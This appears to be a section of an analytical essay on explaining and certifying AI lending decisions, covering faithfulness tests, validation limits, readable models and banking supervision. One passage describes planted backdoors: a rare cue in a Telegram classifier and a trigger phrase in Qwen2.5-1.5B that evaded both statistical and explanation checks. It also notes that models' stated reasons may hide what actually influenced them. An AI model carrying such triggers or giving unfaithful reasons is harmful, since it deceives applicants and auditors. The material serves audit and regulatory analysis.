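When a language model gives reasons for refusing a loan, a court can check whether the facts and the rule in those reasons support the refusal. This check may be enough to decide whether the refusal was justified. But the European right to an explanation requires the reasons to describe what the lender "actually applied", and the check doesn't establish that they do.

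The omission of a factor from a model's reasons is particularly weak evidence that the factor had no effect. An applicant's postcode may have affected the verdict even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it, just as unmentioned hints changed answers in Young's experiment. An explicit statement such as "this postcode has many defaults" deserves more attention because it gives the auditor a specific influence to test.

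An auditor can test the reasons directly by changing the factors that the model called decisive and checking whether its verdicts follow the stated reasoning. *Position* (2026) develops this test into a formal measure of faithfulness and suggests training models to do well on it. The auditor should also change factors that the model did not mention, such as sex or postcode. The auditor should run each test more than once, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answers, so the auditor should use the same instructions as the lender.

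Human officials may also decide first and write their reasons afterwards, unaware of what influenced them, so it would be inconsistent to reject a model's reasons merely because they came after the verdict. But colleagues and lawyers can hold an official to her stated principle in later cases, a superior can question her about it, and she may lose her job if she lied. A language model is under no such pressure to apply a principle it stated in one case to the next, as GPT-5.2's two answers about the car illustrate.

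A model is much easier to test than a person. If an auditor asks a loan officer to reconsider an application with only the applicant's sex changed, she will probably remember her first decision and try to be consistent. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a language model can answer each version in a separate session, with nothing carried over. This works only while the model is available. Between two of their experiments, they lost access to both of their Llama models and had to use a different one. A lender that expects complaints would need to keep the exact model, its instructions and the applicant's file.

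## Should regulators require certificates, explanations or both?

European and American law entitle rejected loan applicants to reasons, but neither requires a lender to supply a certificate. Some researchers think the law requires the wrong kind of evidence and would rely on tests or proofs instead. Others would require models that people can read directly.

### Testing instead of explaining

Two papers on medicine argue that doctors should care more about whether a system works than about how it works. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. Theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that evidence of a system's accuracy on a specific task should count for more than an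 explanation.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticise explanations of single decisions in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map can mark the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but it doesn't show what the model detected there. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow in that area will tend to assume the model used the shadow. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and would leave explanation methods to developers and auditors.

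The argument for relying on validation suits medicine because doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis. A lender and an applicant have different interests, and the applicant may need grounds to contest a decision even if the model is usually right. Validation also gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on future cases resembling the tested ones.

### Two models that pass the same tests

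Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a theorem about what such tests can miss. They use "certificate" in a different sense, to mean a test result rather than a proof. Their "prediction-side certificate" is any quantity, such as accuracy, that can be calculated from a sample of inputs, the correct answers and the model's outputs.

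Their "explanation certificate" measures how sensitive the model is to each feature and compares the result with a reference profile. Let *F* be the agreement between the two, with 1 for a perfect match. The theorem is that for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and 1/2, there are two models *f* and *f′*, a population of test cases and a population of later cases such that

1. every prediction-side certificate has the same value for both models on the test cases;
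2. *F*(*f*) = 1 but *F*(*f′*) ≤ 1 − β;
3. on the later cases, *f′* is less accurate than *f* by at least γ.

The proof uses a feature *v* that is 0 in every test case. The first model ignores *v*, and the second adds a multiple of it to the same score:

score of *f′* = score of *f* + *W* × *v*

While *v* is 0, the two models give identical outputs, so no statistic calculated from those outputs can distinguish them.

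Suppose *v* is 1 for people who apply through a phone app that the bank has not yet launched. Both models classify 90% of the test applicants correctly. After the launch, 40% of applicants use the app, and *W* is so large that *f′* approves them all. If half of these app users would default, the accuracy of *f′* falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, while *f* could stay at 90%.

The theorem proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common. A second theorem shows that when features vary slightly in the tests, the two models' test results differ only slightly. Planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears, work in much the same way.

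Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internal structure. That follows only if the auditor is limited to cases drawn from the test population. An auditor who can choose the inputs could set *v* to 1 and watch the decisions change, without seeing any weights.

| Check | *f* | *f′* |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and other statistics on test cases | Same as *f′* | Same as *f* |
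| Running the model with *v* set to 1 | No decision changes | Refusals become approvals |
| Reading the weight on *v* | 0 | *W* |
| Proof that *v* cannot change any decision | Exists | Does not exist |

The last row concerns certificates that are checkable proofs. The paper lists certified robustness among the guarantees that its theorem covers, but a robustness proof also applies to inputs that never occur in the tests. If the permitted changes include *v*, the proof can exist for *f* but not for *f′*. The theorem therefore shows a limit of validation on sampled cases, not of proofs about all inputs.

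The paper's name for *F*, "fidelity", can also mislead, because *F* measures whether an explanation agrees with a reference, not whether it is true of the model. A completely truthful explanation of *f′* would reveal its weight on *v* and therefore get a low score.

The explanation check can miss an attack too. In one experiment, researchers planted a rare cue in the training data of a program that predicts which Telegram messages people will forward widely. Adding the cue to other messages then fooled the program 88% of the time, up from 28%, while its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. The explanation's distance from the reference grew from 0.10 to 0.18, a useful signal, but the attacked program would still have passed because the paper elsewhere sets the limit for a valid certificate at 0.20.

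In a second experiment, the researchers planted a trigger phrase in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When a fifth of the messages in one class contained the phrase, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Neither the prediction statistics nor the explanation check revealed the attack, because the researchers ran both on messages without the phrase. They report this as a limit of their method.

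If a vendor offers a model only as an online service, a regulator cannot rule out a hidden dependence from good test results. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest auditing the model at the vendor, depositing its weights with a third party, or examining it inside secure hardware.

### Whether explanations help people decide

Regulators often expect a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes, and explanations might help with that. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collects results from 25 papers and 29 tasks in which an AI system recommended an answer and a person made the final decision. It examines whether the person and the system together did better than either alone.

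With explanations, a person and an AI working together clearly did better than the better of the two alone on only five of the 29 tasks. They also did better on another three, but people did as well on those when they saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. On the remaining 21, which included lending, predicting reoffending and treating sepsis, the pair did not beat the better of the two.

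Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In one of the five successes, people had to say whether a maze had a way through. A person can confirm that it does in seconds by checking a highlighted path, but finding a path takes much longer. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science. The comparison is limited because an incorrect path does not prove that the maze has no way through.

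Suppose a system is right in 60% of cases and a person working alone is right in 70%. If the system's explanation only persuades her to agree, the pair is right in 60% of cases. If she can instead recognise every wrong answer and solve those cases herself, getting 70% of them right, the pair is right in 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88% of cases.

Most explanations in the studies listed influential features, which describe how the system reached its answer but don't help anyone check that answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to checking, though they accept that it may matter for finding faults. Their argument is weaker because they classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. They also restrict their claim to people who decide with AI advice, so it does not cover an applicant who wants to correct her file.

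*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

A loan officer cannot verify in advance whether an applicant will repay, so a list of the features that most influenced a model's decision probably won't make her a better safeguard against its errors. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, also have doubts about human review and have suggested that overall accountability matters more.

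### Rejecting post-hoc explanations

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, accept that people need explanations but object to how policy defines them. They argue that policies often overlook the difference between post-hoc explanations and *ante hoc* ones, which come from a model that people can understand as it is. They want policymakers to decide which kind each context requires, especially where the risks are high. They would assess an explanation by whether it is clear and concise for a person, and whether it is complete and accurate about the model.

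All three work for PolyML, a young company with its own machine-learning technology, so they might benefit from stricter rules. They also leave generative AI out of their proposals.

A general ban on post-hoc explanations would go too far because it would exclude most counterfactual explanations, which are easy to check against the model. A regulator could instead require firms to test each explanation against the model, however they produced it.

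### Models that people can read

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues for models that don't need a separate explanation. If a simple explanation matched a complex model perfectly, the firm could use it as the model, but if it doesn't match, it is wrong for some of the people the model makes decisions about.

Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features. Her example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for

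- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary program in the *Loomis* case. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would require firms to report how well readable models do on the same task.

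This proposal has many advantages for credit scoring. It also makes certificates easier to produce, because software can quickly find an abductive explanation for a small tree. A readable model can still be unfair, as the example's use of age and sex shows, but the people it affects can see what to object to.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that many fields can no longer choose a decision tree over a language model, because a decision tree cannot read letters, medical notes and case files. Leonelli's "glassbox" proposal uses a language model for the reading and a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, for the reasoning.

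1. Experts and public authorities choose the variables, such as employment, income and residency, and specify how they are related.
2. A language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each variable.
3. The network calculates the probability that the claimant is eligible. If the proposed values conflict, it returns a question to the language model.
4. A language model puts the result into ordinary language, and the system keeps a full record of the calculation.

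A claimant could then challenge one variable or one assumed relationship. Leonelli argues that with SHAP or LIME, a claimant could challenge only an approximation of the model.

The proposal is a design that has not been tested in an experiment, and Leonelli identifies the second step as its most uncertain part. Suppose 20% of claimants have a job, and the language model says it is 90% sure that this claimant does. The network could adopt the 90%, or it could treat the model's reading as evidence that is nine times as likely if she has a job as if she doesn't. The second method would raise the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of only 69%. The right choice depends on what the model's 90% means, and nobody has a general answer. Other problems Leonelli lists as unsolved are how to choose the relevant part of the network before the documents have been understood, and when to stop sending questions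 back.

The values from the documents remain input assumptions, and the text in the last step could misstate the calculation. A template would avoid such misstatements. Rudin's simpler remedy still works for tabular credit data, which can be read without a language model.

### No verdict without a certificate

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that AI systems should not give a flat yes or no on high-stakes public matters unless they can supply a certificate. In Jülich's example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. A high accuracy rate would not entitle the chatbot to answer yes or no, because the rate gives the citizen nothing to examine in this case.

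Jülich's certificate is broader than a proof because it contains the evidence, the way the system broke the claim into parts, and the standard it applied. Auditors must be able to check it and the public must be able to contest it. A citizen might accept a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms but still ask why "serious" corruption starts at $500,000, and the institutions that set this threshold would have to defend it.

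The system may assert the claim, deny it, or return "Undetermined". A denial needs its own certificate, so a failure to prove corruption would not count as proof of innocence. Jülich shows why the third answer is necessary with a simple logical result he calls a design lemma. A system that gives a certified yes or no in every case within its scope is, in effect, a procedure for deciding all those cases. Where no such procedure exists, a system that must always answer yes or no will give some verdicts without grounds, exclude the hard cases, or treat missing proof as disproof, as the trading gateway did when it labelled every unproved order "Refuted".

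An answer of "undetermined" is harder to accept from a lender than from a chatbot, because the lender's customer gets no money in the meantime. Someone would have to decide those cases by a deadline and give reasons. Few members of the public would examine the certificates. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues in which source citations and similar cues did not make people significantly more likely to check an answer. He concludes that the grounds must exist before the system gives an answer. The finding also suggests that auditors, journalists and opponents would do most of the checking.

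### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with quantified safety guarantees, and they describe three components:

- a world model, which predicts how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

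The result could be a statement such as "the probability of serious harm is at most ε". This is a stronger kind of claim than the bank's proof about its 43% rule, because it concerns what will happen and not just what follows from the records.

Dickson (2024) disputes this step in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof gives certainty about symbols, and that certainty extends to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. For the most important threats, he argues, nobody has accurate enough models of physics, biology or human behaviour, or the measurements to go with them.

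A short calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the world model's probability for any event is wrong by at most δ. Then

real probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If the proof gives an ε of one in a million but δ could be one in a hundred, the real guarantee is about one in a hundred. Making the model more accurate would improve that guarantee far more than strengthening the proof. A defender could reply that operators can use deliberately pessimistic models and switch a system to a safe mode when its predictions start to fail. This helps with gradual departures from the model but less with sudden, irreversible harm.

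Dickson's objection is weaker for many duties in finance. A proof that an order stays within a $1 million limit needs correct records, but no model of the economy. The objection is stronger in medicine, where a proof that a drug will not harm a patient would need a model of her body good enough to replace clinical trials.

### What a duty to supply certificates could go wrong on

A general duty to provide certificates would reward firms for proving whatever is easiest. The bank could certify that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal, and advertise its model as formally verified, while the model still used postcodes to disadvantage applicants from whole neighbourhoods. Regulators could prevent this only by choosing for themselves which properties firms must prove.

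Another objection is that certified answers and zero-knowledge proofs cost much more to produce than unchecked results. Large banks could afford this more easily than small ones. Firms might also choose a less accurate model because it is easier to verify.

Someone like CK could not have learned from a certificate what to dispute, so a duty to supply certificates would have to supplement the duty to explain.

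These objections are weakest when the law or the firm has already fixed a precise limit and the harm comes quickly. A regulator could reasonably require a broker to prove that its gateway never lets a day's orders exceed the broker's own threshold. The broker would still have to explain in ordinary language why the threshold is "appropriate". Before requiring a certificate for a duty such as fair treatment, regulators would need an agreed definition of that duty.

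### What supervisors ask for now

Supervisors mostly ask how a firm manages its models, rather than for proofs or explanations of single decisions. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of national banks in the United States, and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for not following it.

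The guidance applies only to methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes fixed rules, so the bank's 43% rule would not count as a model. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving, so the language model that replaced the bank's rule in the earlier example would not be covered either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this second exclusion leaves bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the agencies to reverse it.

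On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what the OCC previously called AI. It has 16 components, including testing, documentation and human oversight. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

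This principle fits the case for checking actions before they take effect, but the framework does not require such checks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Explainability is one of several factors a bank may consider when classifying a system's risk. The law firm also notes the framework's warning that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain but does not change a bank's legal obligations.

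Better Markets responded that the framework ignores the danger of AI refusing creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also accused the OCC of being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The framework tells examiners not to treat it as one, but Morrison Foerster's summary includes a suggestion that boards may set a specific appetite for AI risk. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

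The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) points out that American law already meets part of the first demand. However, the law lacks a standard way to check the reasons that lenders give. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, describes how lenders can validate an explanation technique in the setting where they use it. An independent audit could include the same test.

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that American examiners don't need new rules because they already have usable tools. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella organisation has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations.

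Canada's guideline E-23 is broader. From May 2027, the country's financial supervisor will expect banks and insurers to manage the risks of all their models, including AI, from design to retirement. They must keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk and arrange reviews that suit the rating. Friesen (2026) writes in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that these firms have less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. This information is for the supervisor, so the guideline gives applicants no new explanation.

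The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market. For credit scoring and recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. Outside assessors take part in some other cases, such as many medical devices, and may issue what the act calls certificates, though these contain no proof. For credit scoring, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the other postponed rules.

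Practitioners expect this emphasis on process to continue. Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, in *AI Certification*, summarise two German studies, one including 15 interviews with experts on explanation methods and certification. The experts found explanations useful for detecting biases but not for establishing that a model is safe to use. They considered formal verification and models with transparent reasoning more promising. Fresz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that certification will depend mainly on examining how developers built a system, with the other methods in support.

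### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a strong argument against requiring them. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) proves that an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code meets its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI systems such as Aristotle now write difficult proofs that Lean accepts.

As proofs become cheaper, the cost of deciding what to prove falls much less. Suppose a project spends €90,000 on proofs and €10,000 on writing and reviewing the specification. If proofs become 100 times cheaper, the total drops from €100,000 to €10,900, and the specification accounts for 92% of it. Nearly all further savings would have to come from the specification, which needs lawyers, engineers and compliance officers.

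Proofs that take little effort to produce can make some of that work easier. A firm can ask an AI system to prove many simple consequences of a draft rule and look at the ones that fail, which could expose faults like the missing running total in the trading policy. AI can also draft several formal readings of one sentence and find a case where they give different results, such as the $700,000 order. A compliance officer can then choose between two outcomes without reading Lean. She still has to know which outcome the policy was meant to produce, and the method finds only the differences that a person or program checks for.

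AI proof-writing helps less with large neural networks than with ordinary software. Even a very capable AI cannot prove a false property, and the shortest proof of a true one may be enormous because of the noise in the network's weights. Easier proof-writing therefore favours designs in which a small, conventional program limits what the network can do, like the trading gateway.

It also makes irrelevant certificates easy to produce. A firm that once had to choose a single property to prove could soon prove thousands, and a supervisor would have trouble noticing that an important one was missing. If supervisors followed Lean's advice on untrusted proofs, they would publish the formal properties and firms would supply the proofs. Supervisors would then need staff who can write such properties and a procedure for borrowers, patients and firms to object to them.
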